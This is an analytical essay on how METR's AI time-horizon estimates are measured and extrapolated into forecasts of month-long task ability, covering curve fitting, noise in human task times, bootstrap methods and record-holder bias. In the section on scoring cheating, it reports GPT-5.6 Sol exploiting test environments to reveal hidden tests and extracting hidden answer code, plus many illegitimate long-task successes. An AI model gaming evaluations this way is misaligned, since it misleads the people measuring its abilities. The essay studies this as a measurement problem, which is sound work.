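A shallower curve still has to match an AI model's overall success rate. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong AI model's horizon, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks. For a weak AI model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so the 50% point moves to shorter tasks. The error had therefore raised the horizons of the strongest AI models and tended to lower those of the weakest, which would also make the trend between them look too steep.

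Removing the regularization penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. Kwa and colleagues had found in 2025 that their trend was not sensitive to regularization, but no AI model was then so close to the end of the task suite.

### Barry's tests on Claude Opus 4.6

After the correction, Barry, a researcher at METR, looked for other modelling choices that might matter as much and reported the results in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon and so the least data to constrain the estimate.

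His first test concerned very short tasks. AI models sometimes fail these, even though the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 2.3 where it predicted 90%. These large penalties make the fitted curve shallower, which puts the 50% horizon too high and the 80% horizon too low.

Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. No other AI model's 50% horizon fell substantially under this test.

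He then removed the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, about 15% of the suite. Most AI models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Such a large drop could mean that the AI model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the tasks responsible for the drop. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. The current suite includes five of them. On four of those five, Claude Opus 4.5's success rates ranged from 0 to 50%, while Claude Opus 4.6's ranged from 86 to 100%. These are optimisation problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at such problems in general. Barry suspects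 that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

For his third test, he replaced the curve. Some alternatives allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, for instance by capping the chance of success at 99.5%. Others assumed no formula and fitted a smooth curve or a rolling average to the data. One kept the logistic curve but made it equally steep for all AI models. Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied about 1.5-fold and its 80% horizon about twofold.

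Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and tested how well it predicted the results on the omitted family. The logistic curve with a shared steepness had the lowest error on both of his measures. It also gives Claude Opus 4.6 a much shorter horizon, a little over eight hours, judging by his figures. The data apparently contain too little information to estimate a separate steepness for each AI model, so estimating one adds noise.

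A better match on unseen families is some reason to prefer eight hours to twelve, but Barry spent little time on each alternative and warns that some may contain mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian instead changed the assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They also report that their horizon estimates predict held-out results better than METR's do.

### Noise in human task times

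The curve is fitted as if each task's human time were exact. To measure the error in these times, Barry compared the times of different people who had completed the same task, and compared expert estimates with timed successes for tasks that had both. He concluded that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, where the noise matters most. METR has timed human successes for only five of its 31 longest tasks.

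Random errors in recorded task times lengthen the estimated horizon of an AI model near the end of the suite. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, so a model that passes some of them seems to handle longer work than it does. The errors also flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the horizon further.

As a simple check, Barry capped every task's length at eight hours. This cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so wild overestimates of a few long tasks' lengths cannot be the only reason for the high values.

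His other approach is called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens:

- Barry multiplied the recorded task times by random factors of about the size he had measured, with smaller factors for tasks that several people had completed.
- He made 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels and fitted the curve to every one.
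- He fitted an exponential relation between the amount of added noise and the change in the horizon.
- He extended that relation backwards, past the real data, to the point where the noise would be zero.

For Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's standard curve, the corrected horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% shorter than the uncorrected one. This means that doubling the noise in the data would lengthen the horizon by 56% on average. Across the middle 95% of datasets with roughly that much added noise, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. Barry thinks the reduction for the standard curve is likely 25 to 40%, but says he cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to 50% horizons.

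Correcting for noise lowers the estimate from the shared-steepness curve by only 6%, presumably because that curve can flatten less. Before the correction, the standard and shared-steepness curves give estimates more than three hours apart. Afterwards, they give 7 hours 38 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, respectively. A forecaster who subtracted a third for the curve and another third for the noise would therefore count much of the same error twice.

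Human times could also be too short. METR counts only successful human attempts, and often fewer than half of the attempts on long tasks succeed. People who would have needed longer may have given up, so Kwa and colleagues expect some recorded times for long tasks to be too short. METR also uses a geometric mean, which gives times about 20% shorter than an ordinary mean would. SIMEX corrects only for random error and cannot detect either effect.

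### Inside the published interval

Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside METR's interval, and that the selection of tasks remains the most important source of uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval is 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The tests above give 9 hours, about 7.2 hours and 7.6 hours, all well within it. Combining the use of private tasks only with a correction for noise brings the estimate near the lower limit. The four curves for which he could calculate a result then give between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, and two are just below the limit.

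This is more reassuring about the interval's width than about its centre. The bootstrap measures how much the estimate would vary with different tasks under METR's chosen method. A different method would move the whole interval, and most of Barry's variants move it down. If the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is nearer 8 hours than 12, the upper limit of 60 hours is probably too high.

The drop from 12 hours to 8 is modest in calendar time. It is 0.58 doublings, or about two and a half months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days for AI models released since 2023, measured on the new suite. The published interval spans three and a half doublings, or about 15 months.

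### How to score cheating

The time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended most on what counted as a success. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

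METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | none given |

Discarding the attempts also affects the result, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the horizon. With even less data to constrain the far end of the curve, the upper limit rises to 160 times the estimate. Counting cheating as failure is a strong assumption too, because the AI model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do.

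METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This is a sensible way to assess one model, but it relies partly on the trend, so a forecaster cannot then use GPT-5.6 Sol as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months at a doubling time of 131 days. A forecast that started from GPT-5.6 Sol alone would therefore give a crossing date at least 20 months earlier for any given threshold if cheating counted as success. The interval for the standard scoring, from 5 to 40 hours, covers three doublings, or 13 months.

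A fitted trend reduces the effect because it averages over many AI models. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the last of 12 evenly spaced AI models in an unweighted fit, the change in its score would raise the line at its own release date by about 1.35 doublings, or six months of progress. The line would also become steeper, so the difference would grow for later thresholds.

METR's bootstrap cannot include uncertainty about how to score cheating attempts, because it redraws attempts that reviewers have already labeled as legitimate or not. If cheating attempts count as failures in the original data, they count as failures in all 10,000 redraws. Adding tasks would not remove this uncertainty, since METR would still have to choose a scoring rule.

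The problem extends beyond GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Metavert, METR reported in May 2026 that reviewers had judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. These tasks determine the horizons of the strongest AI models. A forecaster can run the whole analysis under each scoring rule and report the dates separately, or give each rule a probability and combine the results. The second approach produces a single interval, but its width depends on a judgement about cheating that cannot be derived from the task results.

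## METR's 2025 forecast of month-long tasks

The estimated time horizon of any one AI model can be wrong by a factor of two or more. In METR's best-known forecast, Kwa and colleagues fit one trend line to a dozen of these estimates and extend it by about four years to predict when time horizons will reach one working month, or 167 hours.

METR chose a month for two reasons. The first is that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had described an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task. Such a system would have to be better than humans at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees start to finish their training and become useful to a company after about a month. The forecast is narrower than Ngo's idea because METR tests only software and research tasks.

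### The published dates

The trend covers twelve frontier AI models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025. It doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029. The 80% interval for the crossing date is about two years wide, but the paper's introduction gives it as mid-2028 to mid-2031 and the discussion as mid-2028 to mid-2030. Only the second range is two years wide. The 2031 endpoint may be left over from the paper's first version, which gave late 2028 to early 2031.

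The March 2025 version came out before o3. It used 11 frontier AI models and estimated a doubling time of 212 days (171 to 249), with a central date in late 2029. The doubling time hardly changed in the revision, but the central date moved several months earlier because o3, a recent model well above the trend line, raised the extrapolation.

### Errors that all the AI models share

The interval for the doubling time comes from METR's task bootstrap, which redraws the tasks thousands of times and refits the trend each time, but keeps the same twelve AI models.

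AI models' results are correlated because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for different models, even among tasks that take humans equally long. To measure this, Kwa and colleagues compared each model's success rate on a task with the rate its time horizon predicts for a task of that length. The differences have an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models. The raw success rates have a correlation of 0.71, but part of that arises only because every model does better on short tasks.

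An easy or hard draw therefore tends to shift all the horizons in the same direction. Three hypothetical AI models illustrate the effect on a trend. They are released at years 0, 1 and 2, and their true horizons are 10, 40 and 160 minutes. The threshold is 10,240 minutes, or about 171 hours.

| Draw of tasks | Measured horizons (minutes) | Doublings a year | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 10, 40, 160 | 2 | 5.0 |
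| Easy for all three | 20, 80, 320 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Hard for all three | 5, 20, 80 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Hard for the oldest, easy for the newest | 5, 40, 320 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Easy for the oldest, hard for the newest | 20, 40, 80 | 1 | 9.0 |

When the tasks are easy for all three, every horizon is off by a factor of two but the slope is exactly right, so the crossing date is off by one doubling time, or half a year. When errors of the same size point in opposite directions, the slope is wrong too, and the date can be off by as much as four years.

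Real errors are partly shared and partly separate. Suppose that each log horizon has a standard error of 0.5 doublings, which gives a 95% interval of about a factor of two each way. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), that is about how wide its intervals were before AI models neared the end of the task suite. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of the three AI models. The variances are then

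- for the slope: 0.25 × (1 − ρ)/2
- for the height of the line at the average date: 0.25 × (1 + 2ρ)/3

The slope depends only on differences between horizons, so the shared part of the error drops out of it. The height keeps the shared part in full. The threshold is four years after the average date, and the delta method gives these standard errors:

| Correlation ρ | Height (doublings) | Slope (doublings a year) | Crossing date (years) |
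|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

A higher correlation makes the slope more certain and the height less certain. The date becomes more certain overall, because over four years the slope matters more than the height. But even if the slope were known perfectly, the date would still have a standard error of three months. Removing that error would require more tasks, since any additional AI models tested on the same tasks would share it.

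Kwa and colleagues say the errors in their horizons are highly correlated, but the correlation of 0.38 between deviations on individual tasks suggests a more moderate figure, perhaps closer to the 0.4 in the table than to the 0.9. The horizons also don't all depend on the same tasks. GPT-2's horizon depends on 66 tasks METR wrote that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 failed almost every longer task. If the hour-long tasks happen to be ones that o3 does well on, its horizon rises while those of the early AI models stay the same, which makes the trend line steeper.

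When METR expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend since 2023 noticeably steeper.

The new doubling time was still inside the old interval, but METR notes that this is weaker confirmation than it seems. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share 155 tasks, some of them revised, so their estimates should agree more closely than the interval suggests. METR also thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which a bootstrap of the old suite cannot represent.

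### The sensitivity figure

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much the crossing date shifts when they change other parts of the analysis. For each kind of change, they made 10,000 altered versions of the data and calculated a crossing date from each. Their sensitivity figure gives each kind of change a row, where a box marks the middle half of the dates and whiskers run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, an 80% interval.

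The first two rows cover redrawing the tasks and the attempts, or runs. Kwa and colleagues say these two sources together contribute most of the uncertainty. The tasks probably contribute more than the runs, because an AI model that passes a task once usually passes it every time.

Another row shows the result of resampling the AI models, which accounts for the scatter of individual models around the trend. The task bootstrap misses this scatter. If o3 was unusually good for its date, it remains so in every resample of the tasks. Resampling the models sometimes leaves o3 out, although twelve models is a small sample for a bootstrap.

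The row for weighting covers ten combinations of settings. Some reduce the influence of large task families and some do not, and the strength of the regularization penalty varies from 0.01 to 0.2. This is the only row about the analysts' choices, and it can include only the alternatives they thought of. None of the ten removes the penalty. When METR removed it in March 2026, the horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%. A 20% drop delays a forecast that starts from those horizons by about 67 days. The row also omits changes to the scoring rule. Giving credit for partial progress would have raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two, though Kwa and colleagues think that method overstates recent horizons.

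For the row on human task times, Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task's length by a random factor, based on how much times varied between people. Because the factors are independent, their effects largely cancel out over 170 tasks. A consistent error in the human times would not cancel out, and they found one when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified.

The human times for SWE-bench Verified are annotators' estimates. METR's contractors tried four of the tasks that annotators had put at under 15 minutes, and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks rated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours. The annotators had apparently underestimated the short tasks much more than the long ones. This lowers the horizons of weak AI models, which pass mainly short tasks, but has little effect on those of strong models. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench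 Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks.

The resulting trend doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 104 days. Starting from o1's 51 minutes, a 70-day doubling time would reach 167 hours in May 2026, three years before the main forecast. Kwa and colleagues do not believe the 70-day figure, and the contractors' times support their view, although only six tasks were timed. But an error of this kind changes the slope of the trend, and independent random factors will almost never produce such an error.

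Two rows combine all these disturbances. The row for the whole series from 2019 to 2025 gives the 80% interval of about two years. The row for the trend since 2024 alone gives much earlier dates, and in the first version of the paper, half its probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in this trend because it contained only six AI models. Still, the choice of starting year moved the central date by around two years, as much as the full width of the 80% interval for the whole series.

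According to its caption, the figure "does not account for future changes in the trend or external validity concerns". External validity is whether the results carry over to real work. By Kwa and colleagues' own account, the whiskers show the smaller part of the uncertainty.

Kwa and colleagues collected some evidence on real work by scoring the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as surroundings that change on their own or irreversible mistakes. Each additional sign lowered success rates by about 8%. Yet between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. This suggests that messiness lowers the trend without changing its slope, which would delay the crossing date by a fixed amount. The evidence is limited, though, because no task had more than 8 of the 16 signs, and they estimate that writing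 a good research paper would have 9 to 15.

Kwa and colleagues also consider three factors that could change the growth rate. They think training AI models to carry out long series of actions is more likely to speed it up than slow it down, and that limits on computing power will slow it somewhat. They also expect automated AI research to shorten the remaining wait once time horizons reach tens of hours. Two of these factors would make the date earlier, so an interval that leaves out all three may be centred too late as well as being too narrow.

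The threshold depends on a choice of success rate, which the figure keeps fixed. In the first version, horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long as those at 50% and doubled at almost the same speed. Closing that fivefold gap takes about 2.3 doublings, so an AI model that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive about 16 months after one that completes them 50% of the time.

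### A date range from the doubling time alone

A simple estimate of the crossing date uses only the doubling time and its interval. The horizon of o3 was 110 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings short of 167 hours. Those doublings would take 1,080 days at 166 days each, or 1,562 days at 240 days each. Counting from o3's release on 16 April 2025 gives a range of April 2028 to July 2029, with a central date of December 2028.

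That 16-month range is nominally a 95% range, but it is narrower than the paper's 80% range of about two years. If the dates were normally distributed, an 80% range of two years would correspond to a 95% range of about three years, so the shortcut gives less than half that width.

The forecast's range is too narrow partly because the multiplication leaves out the error in its starting point, o3's horizon of 110 minutes. METR's January 2026 list gives o3 a horizon of 94 minutes on the same suite, with an interval of 48 to 165 minutes. That interval spans 1.8 doublings, or about a year of progress.

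The multiplication also applies the error in the doubling time over too few doublings. When its slope changes, a fitted line turns about the average date of its data, roughly mid-2023 for these twelve AI models, rather than its last point. From there to mid-2029 is about 10.6 doublings instead of 6.5, so the 74-day gap between doubling times of 166 and 240 days adds up to 26 months. The rest of the difference comes from the factors in the other rows of the sensitivity figure, which the interval for the doubling time leaves out.

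The shortcut also puts the central date about half a year before the paper's, because it starts from o3. The fitted line gives a time horizon of only about an hour for April 2025, and o3's was nearly twice that. Starting from o3 is right if its lead over the line was permanent and growth then continued at the old pace. If o3 was just a good AI model for its date, the forecast should start from the line. If growth had already sped up, both the line and the shortcut give dates that are too late.

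The interval for the doubling time is also unexpectedly wider on the fast side, extending 41 days below the estimate and 33 days above it. The shortcut's date range therefore extends almost nine months before its centre and seven months after it. A symmetric error in the slope would give the doubling time a longer tail on the slow side, because doubling time is proportional to the reciprocal of the slope. In doublings a year, the estimate is 1.76 and the interval is 1.52 to 2.20, which extends 0.24 below the estimate and 0.44 above it. The bootstrap slopes must therefore be skewed towards fast growth by enough to outweigh the effect of the reciprocal.

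GPT-2 may be the cause. It passed 40% of the shortest tasks, and METR gave it zero on everything else. Its 2-second horizon is close to the bottom of the suite, where there are hardly any shorter tasks to limit how far it can fall in a redraw, and a lower first point makes the trend line steeper. Consistent with this, METR's later intervals for AI models released since 2023, which leave out GPT-2, have the longer tail on the slow side.

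### The forecast and later AI models

The forecast's line can already be checked against AI models released since it was made. The table calculates the line's values by working backwards from a crossing on 1 July 2029, assuming they double every 207 days. These values are approximate because the paper says only "mid-2029". Moving the crossing by two months would change them by about a fifth.

| AI model | Release | Horizon on the line | Measured horizon | Lead over the line |
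|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 h | 2.3 h (first suite) | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 h | 4.8 h (first suite) | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 h | 12.0 h (new suite) | 15 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.2 h | at least 16 h (new suite) | at least 16 months |

By spring 2026 the trend line was at roughly 3 hours, but the measured horizon was at least five times as long. Even at the upper end of the published growth rates, with a doubling every 166 days, o3's 110 minutes would have grown to only 8 hours by April 2026.

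The new suite accounts for part of the lead. Of the AI models that METR measured on both suites, GPT-5 had the largest increase in horizon, 55%. If Claude Mythos Preview's horizon increased as much, it would be around 10 hours on the first suite, still more than three times the value on the line. METR also warns that measurements at that length are unreliable, but even the lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is well over twice the value on the line.

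Claude Opus 4.5 allows a cleaner comparison, because METR measured it on the suite used for the forecast. Its interval on that suite, 1.8 to about 20 hours, includes the trend line's value of 2.0 hours, but the interval overstates how easily Opus 4.5 could have been on trend. Some of its width comes from the chance that the suite is too easy or too hard for AI models in general. An easy suite would have raised the line as well, so this part of the error cannot explain a gap between Opus 4.5 and the line. Excluding it narrows the interval only slightly, since METR describes the error bars for comparisons between AI models as only "a bit smaller".

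The scenario based on recent AI models did much better. The first version of the paper reported a 59-minute horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and a 104-day doubling time from 2024, which together imply a horizon of about 15 hours by April 2026. The scenario's success shows that the main interval left out a real possibility, because the fit to the full series assumed a single growth rate since 2019. Kwa and colleagues still had reason to be cautious about a trend with so few points, and one good result does not show that they should have preferred it.

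Updating the starting point only partly helped other forecasters. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the end of 2026, made before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The author estimated that the long-run pace implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by then. Kwa and colleagues' line gives about 8 hours for that date, while starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours gives 18.5, so the starting point can explain the whole difference. The author raised the median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February, roughly six months earlier than the long-run pace from Opus 4.5 implied. The essay does not take the 12-hour estimate literally because few long tasks support it.

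METR has no reliable measurement near one month (167 hours), so it remains unsettled whether the forecast's range is right. For the range to be right, growth must now slow or the recent measurements must be overestimates. From 16 hours in April 2026, growth at the old pace of 207 days per doubling would reach one month in March 2028, a few months before the 80% interval begins. From the lower limit of 8.5 hours, it would reach one month in September 2028, just inside the interval.

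## A 2026 projection that resamples AI models instead of tasks

Kwa and colleagues calculated their interval for the doubling time by redrawing tasks while keeping the same twelve AI models. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) study whether companies will use AI coding agents to build software they now buy. To estimate when agents could take on larger projects, they extend METR's trend and redraw the AI models instead of the tasks.

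### The projected dates

Malo and colleagues fit two straight lines by least squares to the logarithm of frontier AI models' time horizons, one for releases since 2023 and one for releases since 2019. On the line from 2023, the time horizon doubles every 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154 days), or grows about sevenfold a year. They extend both lines to time horizons of a working day (8 hours), week (40 hours), month (167 hours) and year (2,000 hours).

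| Threshold | Success rate | Line from 2023 | Line from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week | 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Working month | 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Working month | 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Working year | 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

Working backwards from these dates, the line from 2023 passed 8 hours at 50% success around February 2026.

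For the working month at 50%, the 5th to 95th percentiles of 10,000 redraws run from April 2027 to February 2028. Malo and colleagues state that their bands "reflect variation across the selected models, not uncertainty in METR's task sample". The band also leaves out the choice of starting year, and starting in 2019 delays the date by 14 months, more than the band's whole width.

They checked the method by fitting a line only to frontier AI models released in 2023 and 2024 and comparing the line with later models. All eight later models were above it, with a median horizon 3.6 times the predicted one, or about eight months of progress at 129 days per doubling. Eight independent misses on the same side would be very unlikely, but a line that is too shallow puts every later model above it, so the result is closer to one failed forecast than to eight. It also shows a limit of the method, since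 resampling AI models from 2023 and 2024 cannot capture a speed-up that began in 2025.

### How the model bootstrap works

A small example uses seven leading AI models that METR tested. Their 50% horizons were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 121 minutes for o3 (April), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August), 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November), 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 (December), 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview (April). The first three values predate METR's March correction, which affected earlier models less. In a least-squares fit to all seven, the horizon doubles every 112 days and reaches 167 hours around the end of April 2027.

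The model bootstrap then works as follows:

1. Draw seven AI models at random with replacement, keeping each one's release date and horizon together.
2. Fit a new line, counting an AI model twice if it appears twice.
3. Calculate when this line reaches the threshold.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the dates, and take the 500th and the 9,500th as the limits.

The forecaster has to refit the line in every redraw, because fitting it once and reusing the result understates the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about other fitted quantities.

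The spread of dates shows how much the forecast depends on particular releases and on the scatter around the trend. It also includes some of the luck in the choice of tasks. If the tasks happen to suit one AI model and not the others, that model's result moves away from the trend line, and the bootstrap treats the deviation like any other scatter.

Resampling the AI models misses the error they all share from the choice of tasks. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks can move the whole trend line while leaving the points close to it. The seven horizons scatter about the line by only 0.27 doublings, or a factor of 1.2, while METR's interval for a single horizon typically extends a factor of two or more in each direction.

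### Too few AI models to redraw

With seven AI models, a redraw has a (6/7)⁷, or 34%, chance of leaving out the newest one, Claude Mythos Preview. Without it, the doubling time in the example rises from 112 to 117 days and the crossing date moves about a month later. The chance of leaving out the newest model rises slightly in a longer series, to 35% with 12 AI models and toward 37% as the number grows, but each model then has less influence on the line.

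Redraws of seven contain only 4.6 different AI models on average, and 8% contain three or fewer. A band from the 5th to the 95th percentile discards 10% of the redraws, so lines fitted to so few models can have a large effect on its limits. The band also lacks the small-sample correction that Student's t distribution provided in the worked benchmark, so it can be too narrow even though some redraws give extreme dates.

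The bootstrap also assumes that the AI models are independent. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came from the same developer less than three months apart, and presumably shared much of their design and training. If one is above the trend, the other probably is too. Suppose releases come in pairs whose deviations from the trend have a correlation of 0.5. By the design-effect formula, the variance is then about 1.5 times what the bootstrap assumes, and the band should be roughly 22% wider.

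A forecaster can instead resample whole groups of related AI models. But all seven models in the example come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so grouping them by developer would leave only two groups to resample.

### Choosing the record-holders again

Many forecasters fit their trend line only to AI models that set a record at release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, extrapolates the scores of models that were state of the art when they came out. A model can set a record because it is more capable or because the tasks happened to suit it, so the scores of record-holders tend to be too high.

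Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect, known as the winner's curse. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted the 500 tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%. Xu and colleagues redrew the tasks 5,000 times, reranked all the entries each time, and estimated that the leading score was 0.9 percentage points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were under 0.9 points.

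Each of their redraws contains only 268 tasks, because the standard bootstrap is unreliable when entries are nearly tied. They multiply the estimated inflation by √(268/500) to scale it to the full benchmark. To test the method on 14 benchmarks, they ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.4 to 0.7 points.

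The same effect can shift a trend in time horizons. Suppose two equally capable AI models come out together, each horizon has a standard error of 0.5 doublings, and the errors have a correlation of 0.4. The higher measured horizon is then 0.22 doublings too high on average. If every record were inflated by this amount, the crossing date would be about a month too early at a doubling time of 129 days. METR's measurements are noisier for recent AI models, so the inflation may grow over time and also make the trend line too steep.

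To account for this, a forecaster has to choose the record-holders again in every redraw, starting from all the AI models tested. According to Metavert, Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 6.4 hours. It didn't set a record because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12.0 hours. In a redraw without Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be a record-holder, since the previous best was GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours. A bootstrap that starts from a fixed list of record-holders leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro out of every redraw.

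METR's data include few such runners-up. In January, METR (2026) had measured only 14 of the 33 AI models from its earlier set on the new suite, partly because some of the others were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Eleven of the 14 counted as state of the art.

### Leaving out horizons above 16 hours

Malo and colleagues follow METR's rule and leave out AI models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable. The rule excludes Claude Mythos Preview, which has a horizon of 17.4 hours.

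The rule selects AI models by the same quantity that the line is meant to predict. Near the limit, it removes AI models above the trend and keeps those below it, which can make the line too shallow. The effect is still small in the seven-model example, where leaving out Mythos Preview delays the crossing date by only a month.

This effect grows as the trend passes the limit. Suppose METR had tested two more AI models released in August 2026, when the example's line is at about 33 hours, and measured horizons of 15 and 71 hours. One is below the line and the other above it, each by a factor of about 2.2, so including both would leave the doubling time at 112 days. The rule would drop the 71-hour model and Mythos Preview but keep the 15-hour model, which would lengthen the doubling time to 140 days and move the crossing date more than five months later.

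The rule also does a poor job of separating precise estimates from imprecise ones. It keeps Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval spans 3.5 doublings, but removes Mythos Preview, whose interval spans only 2.7.

A forecaster can treat the unreliable values as lower bounds instead, a method called censored regression. The fit uses the probability of each AI model's measured horizon, given the line and the scatter, except that for an AI model above the measurable range it uses the probability of any horizon over 16 hours. The exact value above 16 hours then doesn't affect the fit, but the AI model still counts as evidence of fast growth. In the seven-model example, this gives a doubling time of about 111 days, almost the same as taking the 17.4 hours at face value.

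Even the lower bound is uncertain, since Mythos Preview's interval begins at 8.5 hours. A more careful fit would include the measurement error too. Ending the series on a fixed date would also avoid the bias, because the cutoff would no longer depend on the horizons, but it would discard the newest evidence.

### Redrawing tasks and AI models together

The two bootstraps measure different sources of uncertainty. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, resamples tasks to put intervals on its leaderboard and resamples AI models to put an interval on a correlation between two measures across models. A forecast of when AI in general will reach a threshold depends on both the sample of tasks and the sample of models.

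| Method | What is redrawn | What is held fixed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task bootstrap | Task families, tasks and attempts | The AI models | How far the date could move if these AI models had faced other tasks of the same kind |
| Model bootstrap | AI models | The tasks and the measured horizons | How far the date could move with other AI models from the same period, on the same tasks |
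| Both together | Tasks, attempts and AI models | The scoring rule, the type of curve and the type of trend | How far the date could move with other tasks and other AI models of the same kind |

For AI models released since 2023, METR's task bootstrap gave a doubling time of 131 days in January, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. Metavert reports that METR's later fit gives 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. Malo and colleagues' interval of 102 to 154 is nearly the same, but this agreement doesn't confirm either interval, because the two describe partly different errors. If those errors were independent, the combined interval would extend about 37 days either side of the estimate, instead of 26 or 27. The true margin is probably smaller, because both methods include the chance variation specific to individual AI models, which this calculation counts twice.

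Statisticians call data like these crossed, because every AI model attempts tasks from the same set. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) warns that redrawing individual results from crossed data can be seriously misleading, because it treats every result as independent. Suppose differences between AI models, differences between tasks and the remaining noise all have the same variance. With seven AI models and 228 tasks, redrawing individual results would then give a standard error for the overall average about nine times too small. The pigeonhole bootstrap instead redraws the AI models and the tasks separately.

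*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives a simple rule for the results. If one draw includes a participant A times and the other includes an item B times, their shared result counts A × B times. For time horizons, the calculation has two stages:

1. Draw task families and then tasks, and use this same draw for every AI model. Draw attempts separately for each AI model.
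2. Fit each AI model's success curve again to get its new horizon.
3. Draw AI models with replacement from the full list and choose the record-holders again.
4. Fit the trend line and calculate the crossing date.

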